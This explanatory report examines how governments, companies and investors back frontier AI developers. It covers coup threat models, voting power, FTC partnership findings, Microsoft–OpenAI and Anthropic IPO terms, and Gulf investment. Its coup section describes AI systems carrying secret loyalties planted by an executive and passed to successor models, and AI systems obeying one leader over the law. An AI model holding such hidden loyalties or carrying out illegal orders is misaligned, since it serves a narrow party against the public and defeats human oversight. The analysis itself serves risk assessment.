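# Outside Backing for a Single Developer of Powerful AI: How It Works, How to Assess It and How to Limit It

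## What outside backing is and how control of powerful AI could become concentrated

Outside backing is help that a government, company or investor gives to another party's effort to gain control of powerful AI systems. The help may be money, contracts, favourable legal treatment or compute (the chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run AI models). It may also be covert, such as espionage against a competitor. The party that helps is the outside backer, and the party it helps is the favoured actor. The favoured actor is usually a developer, meaning an organisation that trains advanced AI models, but is sometimes a political leader or a government. An outside backer does not run the AI project itself, so a ministry that sets up and staffs its own laboratory is a developer.

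Most outside backing is ordinary business. Developers routinely seek outside money because frontier models, those at or near the highest capability that exists at the time, cost so much to train. But some of this backing could lead to a concentration of power, in which a few people can make decisions for many others without effective checks. Research on this danger has mostly covered the people who run AI projects, governments and armies, and has said little about those who finance, supply or protect them. Claims about outside backers are therefore largely inferred from research on the people who run these organizations.

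### Helping, owning and directing

An actor controls powerful AI to the extent that it can decide what AI systems people build, how they deploy them and who gets the benefits, regardless of who holds the shares. This definition draws on an interview that Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the AI strategy institute Forethought, gave to 80,000 Hours, which offers career advice on large global problems. She suggested that these three questions will come to matter most.

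Helping a developer, owning part of it and directing it are different things, though public argument about AI funding tends to run them together. A cloud company that rents chips to a developer at a discount helps it but may have no say in what it does. A pension fund with a small block of non-voting shares owns part of the developer but does not direct it. A government agency that neither helps nor owns the developer can still direct when it releases a product if the developer needs a licence to export it. Help or ownership lets a backer direct the developer when it comes with a control right, which is a legal or contractual power to appoint directors, veto decisions, withhold resources or direct use. Dependence can have the same effect, because a developer that can get its compute from only one supplier will listen to that supplier whatever the terms of their contract.

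An assessor who looks only at equity percentages will overlook the influence of suppliers. Some large investments are routine finance, so treating every one as a bid for power will raise false alarms. Backing can also be dangerous when the backer directs nothing and asks for nothing in return, because giving one leader a decisive advantage changes who holds power.

### Open or covert, strengthening or weakening

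Backing differs in whether the backer acts openly or covertly, and in whether it strengthens the favoured actor or weakens that actor's rivals. The four combinations look like this (the examples are illustrations, not recorded cases):

| | Strengthens the favoured actor | Weakens its rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Open | An investor announces that it will pay for one developer's data centres | A government restricts competing developers and cites national security |
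| Covert | An intelligence service steals a foreign developer's trained model and passes it to a domestic one | A state helps a developer to sabotage a competitor's training runs |

Both entries in the right-hand column adapt possibilities that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) raise in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for Forethought. They suggest that a leading project might lobby for limits on its competitors and could plausibly justify them on national security grounds, particularly in a cold or hot war. They consider sabotage risky for the saboteur, but more likely if the government supports it or if AI systems become skilled enough to make the attack untraceable. They cite the Stargate project's plan to build 20 data centres for $500 billion as an example of the scale that open support can reach.

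Assessors can use the classification to work out where to look for evidence. Contracts and filings record open support, while covert support leaves traces only in unexpected places, if at all. Backing that weakens rivals does not appear in the favoured developer's accounts, so an inquiry confined to those accounts will miss it. Some deals belong in both columns of the table. An exclusive contract for scarce chips, for example, supplies one developer and keeps those chips from its rivals.

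### How a small group could seize power

Davidson and his co-authors are concerned with AI-enabled coups, illegitimate seizures of state power by a small group that relies on advanced AI instead of human supporters. In AXRP's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson distinguishes two kinds of coup that happen without AI. They are military coups and executive coups, in which a sitting head of state removes the checks on the office one after another. His best example of an executive coup is Venezuela. He draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain that soldiers in a military coup want to end up on the winning side, so the plotters mainly need to convince them that the outcome is already decided. That is why very small forces sometimes succeed, as in 1967, when sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey.

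Both kinds of coup need people, who can refuse to take part. Davidson's central claim is that sufficiently capable AI would remove that need. He means AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence, far beyond the systems available when the report came out in April 2025. He argues from mechanisms, which he illustrates with invented scenarios, and identifies three risk factors. The points at which an outside backer could become involved are inferences from those mechanisms.

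Singular loyalty is an AI system's open obedience to one leader above law or institution. It starts when a government or army replaces staff with AI systems and somebody has to decide whose orders prevail. The leader has legal authority and ordinary reasons to want obedient systems, even without a plan to seize power. Rules that limit this obedience are hard to write because law, norms, instructions and morality conflict, and an AI system may lack the context to tell whether an order is legal. A war or other emergency also leaves less time for review. Davidson and colleagues imagine military robots that engineers train to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear guidance on which comes first. In some circumstances, these robots would carry out an illegal order. In the interview, Davidson suggests that having a tenth of the systems loyal to the plotter could be enough to seize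 power if the rest defaulted to inaction in a crisis.

An outsider could become involved here as a contractor that builds military hardware around another firm's model and accepts the leader's terms, or as a friendly foreign government that pays for the deployment. Investors could also become involved. In one of the report's scenarios, engineers at an AI project ask for ethical constraints beyond what the law requires, and management overrules them for the sake of productivity. A large shareholder could easily side with management.

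A secret loyalty is an AI system's deliberately instilled and undisclosed tendency to advance one party's interests. Unlike a singular loyalty, which could be written into a model specification (the developer's published account of how its models should behave), a secret loyalty contradicts whatever that document says. The report describes how AI research could spread such loyalties. A chief executive has AI systems build the next generation and instructs them to make it secretly loyal to him. That generation designs its successor in the same way. Eventually a government or army buys systems descended from this line, and the chief executive can call on them whenever he chooses.

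The paper distinguishes secret loyalty from a trojan, a modification that makes a model misbehave on a few rare inputs. A secretly loyal system would pursue its principal's interests flexibly, in situations nobody had planned for. According to the paper, it was very difficult as of 2025 to build a secret loyalty into a prominent model without colleagues noticing, because the work was large and would have required many people. Automating AI research would remove that obstacle. It is uncertain whether methods for detecting secret loyalties would keep up with methods for hiding them.

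An outsider gains access to an AI project through people inside it. Davidson and colleagues think major foreign adversaries will likely have some insiders in each other's leading AI projects. They add that a few insiders could accomplish a lot if the backing country supported them with large cyber-offence and research efforts.

Even so, they do not regard foreign adversaries as the main danger. They think the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. They think the most likely beneficiary of a secret loyalty is an executive at a leading project, because an executive can order the work, assign the compute and replace staff who might object. *AI Integrity* (2026) instead assesses nation-states as the most likely to attack the integrity of AI systems, though the risk of exposure and retaliation holds them back.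 These rankings conflict less than they appear to, because a foreign state may well be the most likely to sabotage AI systems but unlikely to use them to seize power. One of that paper's examples is a drone with a hidden flaw that makes it fail to engage an adversary's forces, which would sabotage another country's army without requiring anyone to take over a government.

If insiders are the greater danger, outside backers can still be dangerous, mainly by strengthening an insider. A developer's own government then deserves at least as much attention as a foreign one, since a head of state could both back the project and attempt a coup.

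### Exclusive access and the number of leading projects

Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most capable AI systems. This risk factor requires only that a small group can do far more than everyone else, not that anyone deploys AI throughout the army. Davidson and colleagues expect such a gap in capability to open both between projects and inside them.

Between projects, they start from a field that was already narrow. As of April 2025 only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the results on GPQA Diamond, a demanding test of scientific questions. They then give reasons to expect fewer leading projects:

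- Costs are rising. They cite an estimate that the largest training run will cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. High fixed costs and low costs per extra customer are features of a natural monopoly.
- Once AI can do AI research, the first project to automate that research might pull far ahead within months.
- A government might merge projects into one, to keep powerful systems from rivals and terrorists or to pool compute.

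The same report gives the contrary evidence in a footnote. In a dataset of the models with the highest training costs, four groups appear between 2000 and 2020 and more than twenty after 2020. Followers may be able to come close to the frontier with little compute, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did with its R1 model. Thieves may spread the most capable models, and rising profits may draw in new firms. The report concludes that these reasons are weaker overall. The question is hard to settle because being first is becoming more expensive while catching up is becoming cheaper. By the report's own figures, the cost of a frontier model grows about 2.5 times a year, while the compute needed to reach any given level of performance falls about threefold. Whether that produces a monopoly depends on how much a lead of a year or two is worth, and the report's answer relies heavily on its second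 reason, which nobody has yet been able to test at full strength.

Access to the strongest models could narrow inside a project for reasons that sound responsible. Managers will restrict dangerous capabilities, but the restrictions may not bind the chief executive, who can ask for unmonitored use, citing productivity. Heads of state can make the same demand, citing national security. When AI systems replace the researchers who now need these models for their work, senior leaders may be the only users left.

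An outside backer can increase nearly all of these risks. Its money can keep one developer competing when others can no longer afford to. Its lobbying can secure laws that protect a temporary lead. As a customer or investor, it can ask for the strongest version of a model before anyone else has it. None of this requires a spy or any contact with the training process, so exclusive access is the risk factor that ordinary commercial and legal support can most easily increase.

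The risk factors also reinforce one another. AI systems that do research and openly obey one executive can insert secret loyalties into AI systems at the executive's request. A head of state with exclusive access to a superior AI adviser can ask it which military systems would go along with a coup. A backer that supplied only chips may therefore have unknowingly contributed to a secret loyalty.

### Concentration without a coup

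Hadshar, a co-author of the coup report, thinks seizures of power are only part of the problem. In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, she adds economic forces and what she calls epistemic interference, the erosion of people's ability to understand events and act together. Each of the three reinforces the others. For example, wealth buys influence over institutions, and a confused public is less likely to resist.

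Hadshar describes how power could become concentrated under these conditions in a country such as the United States without military force. Elections continue, but parties use AI systems to help choose candidates, and those systems favour the companies that built them. Few people have jobs, so candidates compete over state handouts, and voters, who are growing richer, are content. Meanwhile, a small group decides foreign policy and investment. Citizens have leverage today because they can strike and governments need their taxes, but they lose it when the government draws its revenue from AI companies and no longer needs their work or their money. Hadshar compares this with the resource curse, the tendency of states that live on oil or diamonds to neglect their citizens. Norway escaped it, perhaps because its democratic institutions were strong before the oil money came, or perhaps because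 oil supplies a smaller share of its revenue (about 30 per cent, on her rough figures, against 70 in the Gulf states). Under the first explanation, a rich democracy that came to depend on AI for nearly everything might also escape, but under the second it probably would not.

The natural objection is that almost nobody wants this outcome, since voters, courts, rival firms and most of today's rich and powerful stand to lose from it, and they have institutions built to prevent it. 80,000 Hours concedes that capabilities may level off, that automated research may not produce a runaway lead, and that ordinary regulation may spread the gains and prevent the worst misuse. People who distrust their own AI systems may also hesitate to attempt a coup with them.

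Hadshar's answer is mainly about speed and visibility. Checks and balances developed over centuries around people working at human speed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that when technology speeds up and institutions do not, the effect is the same as if the institutions had slowed down. Its example is the American drug regulator, which must announce advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead and held a key meeting on a COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that outsiders may find it hard to learn who has the best models or the most compute, or what backroom deals large actors have made. They may also find it hard to tell ordinary collusion from a permanent loss of power. She also fears that the winners could buy off those able to stop them.

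She concedes that if change kept to its usual pace, institutions would probably respond in time. But control could also become concentrated slowly, since a head of state could obtain personally loyal military systems from several evenly matched suppliers over many years. On balance, the objection is strongest against open backing in a slow-moving field, where competitors and courts can see the deal and have time to contest it. It is much weaker against covert backing, however fast the field moves.

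Expert opinion gives some support to taking the risk seriously, though the estimates are less precise than they look. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks over three rounds, in which they saw one another's reasons and could revise their ratings. Those who rated power centralisation gave it on average an 18 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, or 11 per cent if governments and companies made pragmatic efforts to reduce it. These figures are not estimates of the chance of a coup, because the category includes unfair distribution of benefits and a financial loss above $100 billion counts as catastrophic. The panel also judged providers of compute and data to be among the least exposed to most of the risks. If so, some of the most important potential backers have little self-interested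 reason to consider the effects of their help.

### The questions for an assessor

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a demand that suits anyone who must judge a case of outside backing. Concentration by itself does not establish catastrophe or permanent loss of power, and whoever alleges either must explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. An assessor can meet that demand by taking the questions in an order where each answer supplies what the next one needs:

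1. What has the backer given, to whom and on what terms, and does the support strengthen the favoured actor or weaken its rivals?
2. What can the backer now decide, through control rights or through dependence?
3. Would the support determine which developer leads, or for how long?
4. What might the open record omit: concealed money, recruited insiders, or a model that serves an undisclosed party?
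5. If the favoured actor or the backer broke its promises, who would find out, and could they still do anything about it?
6. Should a state put its own support behind a single project at all?
7. Which limits would reduce the danger, and whom would they strengthen instead? Closer government oversight of AI companies, as 80,000 Hours warns, may make a seizure of power by executives harder and one by officials easier.

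## Recording a company backer's stake and working out how much control it gives

A company that backs a developer usually has several ties to it. Amazon owns shares in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and also holds its debt, rents it computing power and sells access to its models. Each tie lets the backer make some things happen at the developer or prevent them. The ties are too different to add into one number, so an assessor should list them before judging how much control they give together.

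### Listing the ties

The table gives the usual effect of each tie. The contract in a particular case may add to it or take away from it.

| Tie | What the backer can make happen | What it can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Voting shares | Shareholder decisions, if it has a majority or finds allies | Decisions that cannot pass without its votes |
| Non-voting shares | Little directly, though it can sell them to someone who may vote | Little, except where the law gives every shareholder a vote |
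| Right to appoint directors | The choice of people who hire and dismiss the chief executive | Board decisions, if its directors have enough seats |
| Observer seat, consultation or advance notice | A hearing before the board decides | Nothing formally, but it gains time to object |
| Veto | Nothing on its own | Whatever the veto covers, such as a sale of the company |
| Cloud contract | Earlier or cheaper access to compute | Training runs and services that need the capacity it withholds |
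| Chip supply | A shift towards its own hardware | Growth beyond the chips it delivers |
| Exclusivity or first release | A flow of customers to its own platform | Sales through rivals, or a launch before its platform is ready |
| Debt or staged funding | Efforts to meet the targets that release the money | Spending or borrowing that the terms forbid |
| Rights to the technology | Its own use, sale or further development of the models | An attempt by the developer to cut it off |

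Each entry also needs an amount, an end date and the event that would change it. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes contracts that Anthropic filed before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. This gives Google no vote, but a developer that must meet such targets to get its money has a reason to release products sooner. Notes worth $42 billion from the chip company Broadcom cover Anthropic's chip rent at 9 per cent interest, which compounds instead of falling due in cash. If Anthropic drew the whole sum at once and the interest compounded yearly, it would owe about $65 billion after five years. The default terms determine what Broadcom could then do, so an assessor should read them before considering the total.

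Each percentage needs to be recorded with the total it is a share of. Rijo reports a cap of 12 per cent on Amazon's stake, whereas a later prospectus puts the stake at 14.7 per cent of all capital stock, and the two figures may be based on different totals. Votes also need their own column. According to Rijo, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, votes the shares of two charities, so a list of owners alone would wrongly attribute those votes to the charities.

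Finally, an assessor should ask how long the developer would need to replace what it lost if the backer used each right tomorrow, and what the backer itself would lose. A supplier that cuts off its largest customer loses that customer's payments, so threatening to do so gives it little leverage if the loss would ruin it.

### Why a share of ownership does not measure control

Suppose three shareholders have 45, 35 and 20 per cent of the votes, and a decision needs a simple majority. No shareholder can pass a decision alone, but any two can, since even the two smallest together have 55 per cent. The holder of 20 per cent therefore has as much voting power as the holder of 45.

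One way to measure this is to list every group that could win a vote and count how often each holder is indispensable to the group. This count is the basis of the Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power. In the example the winning groups are the three pairs and the full trio. Both members of a pair are indispensable to it, while the trio could lose any one member and still win. Each holder is thus indispensable twice, which gives each a third of the total. Small changes in the holdings or the rules produce very different results:

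| Votes (per cent) | Rule | Who can pass a decision | Voting power of first, second and third holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 35, 20 | Simple majority | Any two | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 51, 29, 20 | Simple majority | The first alone | 1, 0, 0 |
| 45, 35, 20 | Two-thirds majority | The first and second together | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 45, 35, 20 | Simple majority, and the third has a veto | The third with either of the others | 1/5, 1/5, 3/5 |
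| 51, 29, 20 | Simple majority, and the third has a veto | The first and third together | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |

Six more percentage points take the first holder from a third of the voting power to all of it. In the fourth row, a veto gives the smallest holder three times the voting power of the largest, but the index does not show that this holder can stop any decision alone and still needs a partner to pass one. The index also treats every alliance as equally likely. If the first two holders always vote together, they act as one holder with 80 per cent, and the third has no power unless it has a veto.

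The right to appoint directors can matter more than any of these changes. Suppose the company has five directors and its charter lets the holder of 20 per cent appoint three. That holder controls everything the board decides by majority, including who runs the company. The other two shareholders, with 80 per cent of the votes between them, control only what the charter or the law reserves for shareholders. A right to appoint one director out of five gives much less control, though that director has the deciding vote when the other four split evenly.

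Anthropic is a real case close to the 51 per cent example. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. The ordinary Class A shareholders together have 49.9 per cent, so they cannot outvote the founders however many shares they buy. Another single share gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a public-benefit body whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, the power to elect most of the board. Neither special share has any economic value. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them, so the trust's power to elect most of the board may not be final.

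### What the Federal Trade Commission found

Much of what the public knows about the private terms of these partnerships comes from a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The report covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic, which were the largest publicly reported partnerships of their kind. In January 2024, the FTC, an American competition and consumer protection agency, used its legal power to order all five companies to answer questions about their business. They supplied information, including internal documents, through September of that year.

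The staff also collected the publicly reported sums:

| | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backer's investment | $13.75 billion | $8 billion | $2.55 billion |
| Developer's promised spending on the backer's cloud | "Billions" | At least $4 billion, before any promise linked to Amazon's latest $4 billion | At least $3 billion |

The second row covers what the staff call circular spending, in which the backer invests and the developer promises to spend much of the money on the backer's cloud. Google's reported investment in Anthropic was smaller than the amount Anthropic had promised to spend with Google. One backer had publicly claimed that its investment and cloud contract were separate, but internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw them as linked. Another reasoned that its risk was limited because it could resell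 the computing capacity or use it itself if the developer defaulted. This affects control as well as profit, because a backer that can use the capacity elsewhere loses less by withdrawing it and can more credibly threaten to do so.

Backers' formal rights varied. According to public reports, Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic. Microsoft had an observer seat on OpenAI's board until it gave it up in 2024, and one person had served on the boards of both companies for more than three years. At least one partnership let the backer's executives advise the developer, and at least one gave the backer advance notice of important decisions. Some backers saw that they might one day acquire their partner outright.

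The commercial terms may have given the backers more influence than these rights did. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model through its own service before launching it on the backer's cloud, so the backer could delay the launch for everyone by being slow. The developer also could not keep substantially better models for its own customers. Another backer wanted to make sure a leading developer did not train its models only on a competitor's chips.

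Knowledge also passed from developer to backer. One backer described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive, and at least one planned to train its own models on the developer's outputs. Some engineers worked inside the partner company, and one respondent called them the main way technical knowledge was passed on. A backer with this knowledge depends less on the developer over time, which shifts the balance of power between them even if the contract stays the same.

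The staff raised three concerns:

- Backers might favour their partners when they allocate scarce compute. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods.
- Developers might find it hard to leave. OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, Azure, in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving them 17 months later.
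- Backers might use confidential information about models, customers and revenue to build competing products.

Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, put the case more strongly in the agency's announcement, warning of lock-in and of start-ups deprived of what they need. The commissioners did not agree on everything, and Ferguson (2025) wrote the *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* for himself and Commissioner Melissa Holyoak.

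The study is good evidence that these rights existed, but it gives little evidence of how often backers used them. Its staff wrote that the consultation rights varied in how far backers had exercised them and how much the rights could affect a developer's daily work. The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, so merger-law decisions on the partnerships are a separate matter. They also anonymised most of the internal documents, so a reader often cannot tell which backer had which right. An assessor with legal powers should ask for the contracts.

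### The dispute over OpenAI's leadership in November 2023

Someone looking only at formal rights would have expected Microsoft to play almost no role when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. A non-profit board controlled the company, and Microsoft had no seat on it. According to Windows Central's *The work we're doing together remains ambitious*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was reportedly furious that the dismissal took him by surprise. Any rights Microsoft had to advance notice gave it no useful warning of the decision that mattered most.

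Several groups then put pressure on the board. Investors pushed for Altman's return. On 20 November Nadella announced that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had resigned in protest, would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter in which they threatened to follow the two men unless the board resigned, and said Microsoft had assured them all of jobs. Within five days of the dismissal, OpenAI agreed to take Altman back under a largely new board.

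Windows Central argues that Altman owes his position to Microsoft. This view has some merit. A threat by hundreds of people to resign is much more credible if one employer will hire them all and can give them the chips to continue their work. Microsoft could also have carried on with OpenAI's technology. During the dispute, Nadella told an interviewer that "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation", a remark the FTC staff quote. The board could dismiss Altman, but it could not count on keeping the staff or on keeping the technology from a competitor.

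But the offer would have achieved little if the staff had supported the board, because Microsoft would then have hired only two executives and a few of their colleagues. The employees had their own reasons to want Altman back, including a planned sale of staff shares that the crisis put at risk, and the directors had not convincingly explained his dismissal to them. Nobody can say whether the staff would have won without Microsoft's offer. It is safest to conclude that the offer made a successful revolt more likely, and that Microsoft, the employees and the other investors share the credit.

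Microsoft afterwards received a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up the following year. Its informal power had helped to reverse a decision, but that is weaker than the power to choose the company's policy. In a similar case, an assessor should check whether the backer could employ the developer's staff, supply their compute and lawfully use the developer's models from the first day. A backer that can do all three has a strong bargaining position in a crisis even if it has no votes.

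### Microsoft's terms with OpenAI since April 2026

Microsoft and OpenAI have since loosened their ties. Microsoft (2026) published the main terms of an amended agreement on 27 April, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) added details from people who knew about the negotiations.

| Subject | Before the amendment | Since the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Microsoft had the exclusive right to host OpenAI's models | OpenAI can use any cloud, but its products launch first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them |
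| Licence to models and products | Exclusive, and OpenAI could end Microsoft's access if it built artificial general intelligence | Non-exclusive through 2032, without that condition |
| Payments by OpenAI | A share of revenue, reportedly 20 per cent | The same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap whose size is not public |
| Payments by Microsoft | 20 per cent of its revenue from selling access on its own servers | None |

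Microsoft also remains OpenAI's largest shareholder, and The Irish Times puts its stake at $135 billion. Prior (2026) reports in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* that Microsoft's revenue from commercial arrangements with OpenAI was $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, and that OpenAI owed it $6.0 billion at the end of that year. That one year's revenue was well above the $13.75 billion Microsoft had reportedly invested by late 2024, so Microsoft would lose a great deal of money by cutting OpenAI off.

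On balance, the amendment reduced Microsoft's power to block. Microsoft can no longer keep OpenAI's products off other clouds, though it can still insist on launching them first, a much smaller restriction. Its fallback position is also weaker. OpenAI told The Irish Times that it was winding down transfers of frontier research to Microsoft, apart from what Microsoft needs to sell the products, so Nadella's 2023 claim will be less true of each new generation of models.

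Microsoft's position improved in one respect, though. Under the old agreement, OpenAI could have cut off Microsoft's access once it reached artificial general intelligence, defined as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Microsoft now keeps its access through 2032 however capable the models become. This term may matter more than the size of the shareholding to anyone worried about who could use the most powerful systems.

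### Anthropic's backers after its share sale

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. It and its co-founders sold $81.3 billion of stock, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Seven companies that make chips or sell computing power bought another $26 billion privately. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* lists them as Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC.

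The figures for the largest holdings come from an amended prospectus, as summarised in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. The same outlet's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut* reports Nvidia's purchase.

| Backer | Reported holding after the sale | Votes on general matters | Other ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.7 per cent, or 23.8 per cent if all its notes became shares | None | Cloud services, its own AI chips, convertible notes |
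| Google | 13.7 per cent, up from about 12.6 per cent | None | Cloud services, its own AI chips, funding tied to revenue targets |
| Nvidia | $10 billion bought in the private sale, less than 1 per cent of the company | None from these shares | A leading supplier of AI chips |

Anthropic enlarged the offer after publishing these percentages, so the final ones may differ slightly. Amazon's lower figure reflects an ownership cap that it chose not to waive. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* lists many smaller investors, including GIC, a Singaporean state-owned fund.

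Amazon and Google thus own more than a quarter of Anthropic but cannot vote on its general affairs. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, their Class N shares generally become ordinary voting shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon could therefore create a large voting shareholder by selling its block once its required holding period ends. That buyer could not win a general vote against the founders while they hold 50.1 per cent of the votes. But if fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for 90 days in a row, their special share disappears after a 450-day transition. The buyer's votes could then decide many matters, although the trust would still elect most of the board.

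These companies have more power over Anthropic as suppliers than as shareholders. Anthropic has committed about $900.9 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due within a year of the end of September 2026. Its revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. It can survive for some time without new investment, since thezvi puts its cash at $131 billion even before the share sale. But cash cannot replace missing chips at short notice, and a backer that delivered late could delay a training run without breaking any rule about shareholders.

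### The defence of such ties, and when it fails

Developers have a good argument for accepting this kind of backing. In April 2024 Amodei said that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that he expected costs to reach $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Very few start-ups could raise that much from ordinary investors. One company told the FTC that only a few developers could go much further than the best existing models, and that partnerships with cloud companies were an important way to get enough compute. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all build their own models. If they had refused to back anyone else, they might now be the only companies developing frontier models, and power over AI would be more concentrated.

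Defenders can also argue that several backers keep one another in check. If Amazon withheld capacity, Anthropic could turn to Google, which would have good reason to help. OpenAI's recent history supports this. Windows Central reports that Microsoft considered legal action in March 2026 over OpenAI's $50 billion agreement with Amazon. A month later, Microsoft gave up its exclusivity. With a second large partner, a developer could bargain for terms it might not have obtained from a sole partner.

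The argument that a developer needs money from company backers weakens as the developer grows. Investors ordered nearly seven times as many Anthropic shares as were on sale, so by November 2026 the company could raise huge sums from investors who weren't its suppliers. It still raised about a quarter of its $107.3 billion from technology companies in its supply chain. A lack of other investors no longer justifies this, though there may be other good reasons, such as priority access to chips.

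Two backers can limit each other's control only if the developer can move its work between them in time. Amazon and Google each offer their own AI chips only through their own clouds, and software written for one type of chip needs rewriting for another, so the two companies restrain each other only for work that can run on both. An assessor should ask the developer's engineers how many weeks a move would take and compare the answer with the length of a training run.

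It also fails if the backers want the same thing. Amazon has large agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Microsoft owns shares in both. Companies invested in both developers have less reason to help one against the other, and they may share an interest in limiting a third developer's access to chips or in laws that protect the current leaders. Warning signs include joint lobbying, similar exclusivity clauses and refusals to supply newcomers.

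Backers who check one another do not necessarily check the developer's own leaders. Investors without votes have few ways to restrain an executive whom their money has strengthened. They could stop supplying compute, but this would hurt their own investment and might come too late. Giving Amazon and Google votes would make them a stronger check on Anthropic's founders, but it would also give two competing AI developers a say in how Anthropic is run.

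## Assessing investment by foreign governments

A foreign government can have any tie to a developer that a company can, such as shares or cloud contracts. It may also own the land and power stations that a data centre needs, and it makes the laws that apply to the site. The main cases so far come from the Gulf, where the same few people may run an investment fund, a data-centre company and part of the security services. An assessor who examines each deal alone will miss that these people could offer a favour in one deal in return for something they want in another.

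### What a state may want

Profit is the simplest motive for a foreign government to invest. MGX, an investment company in Abu Dhabi, raised close to $50 billion in 2026 and took money from outside investors, as Dina (2026) reports in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*. Those investors expect a profit, which limits how freely MGX can spend their money on political aims. The Emirati state news agency, WAM, reports in *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's third board meeting of 2026* (2026) that the board discussed selling some holdings to pay investors early. A fund that mainly wanted influence over developers would have less reason to sell.

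States also want access to models and want computing capacity on their own soil. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* counts the Gulf states among the middle AI powers, which hope to depend less on Washington and Beijing by excelling at one part of the supply chain. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) also wants to sell AI services abroad. In *UAE unveils world's largest AI chip with 4 trillion transistors* (Saseendran, 2026), Peng Xiao, head of the state-backed Abu Dhabi AI company G42, says that cables from the UAE can serve about 4 billion people between Singapore and Milan with a delay of less than a tenth of a second.

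A state might also want a say in the developer's decisions, such as which countries may use its models. Reports on the Gulf deals mention no board seat or veto, so any influence would have to be informal.

Finally, a state may invest to win favour with the developer's own government. The UAE needs American approval to import the best chips. Its ambassador in Washington says in Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026) that his country has committed to investing $1.4 trillion in the United States over a decade and is "not hedging". Stakes in American developers could help too, because a company that wants Emirati money or data centres has a reason to support Emirati requests for chips.

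Non-voting shares obstruct only the attempt to direct the developer's decisions by vote. A state can pursue its other aims through contracts and goodwill.

### The main Gulf holdings

MGX has backed all three American developers considered here. G42 and Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investor, founded MGX. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, also controls G42 and is the UAE's national security adviser, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*. MGX was also one of the first funders of Stargate, the American data-centre project announced in January 2025, according to Arab 48's *بمشاركة "سوفت بنك" و"إم جي إكس* (2026).

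Saudi Arabia's largest holding of this kind came through the Saudi AI company Humain. Humain invested $3 billion in Elon Musk's AI developer, xAI, in February 2026, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Humain became a significant minority shareholder, but its stake was due to convert into shares of SpaceX, the much larger company that xAI merged with.

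| Investor and developer | Discussed | Committed | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX and other Emirati funds, in OpenAI | Up to $10 billion in October 2026 | Unstated parts of a $122 billion round in March 2026 and of the next round that autumn | An unstated amount; all investors in the autumn round had together paid $11 billion by 6 November |
| MGX, in Anthropic | No separate figure | An unstated part of a $65 billion round in 2026 | An unstated amount |
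| Humain, in xAI | No separate figure | $3 billion of a $20 billion round | $3 billion |

The Qatar Investment Authority, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), joined Anthropic's September 2025 funding round. Anthropic named the fund as an investor but did not give the size of its stake, so an assessor would need to see the contract to know what rights the fund has.

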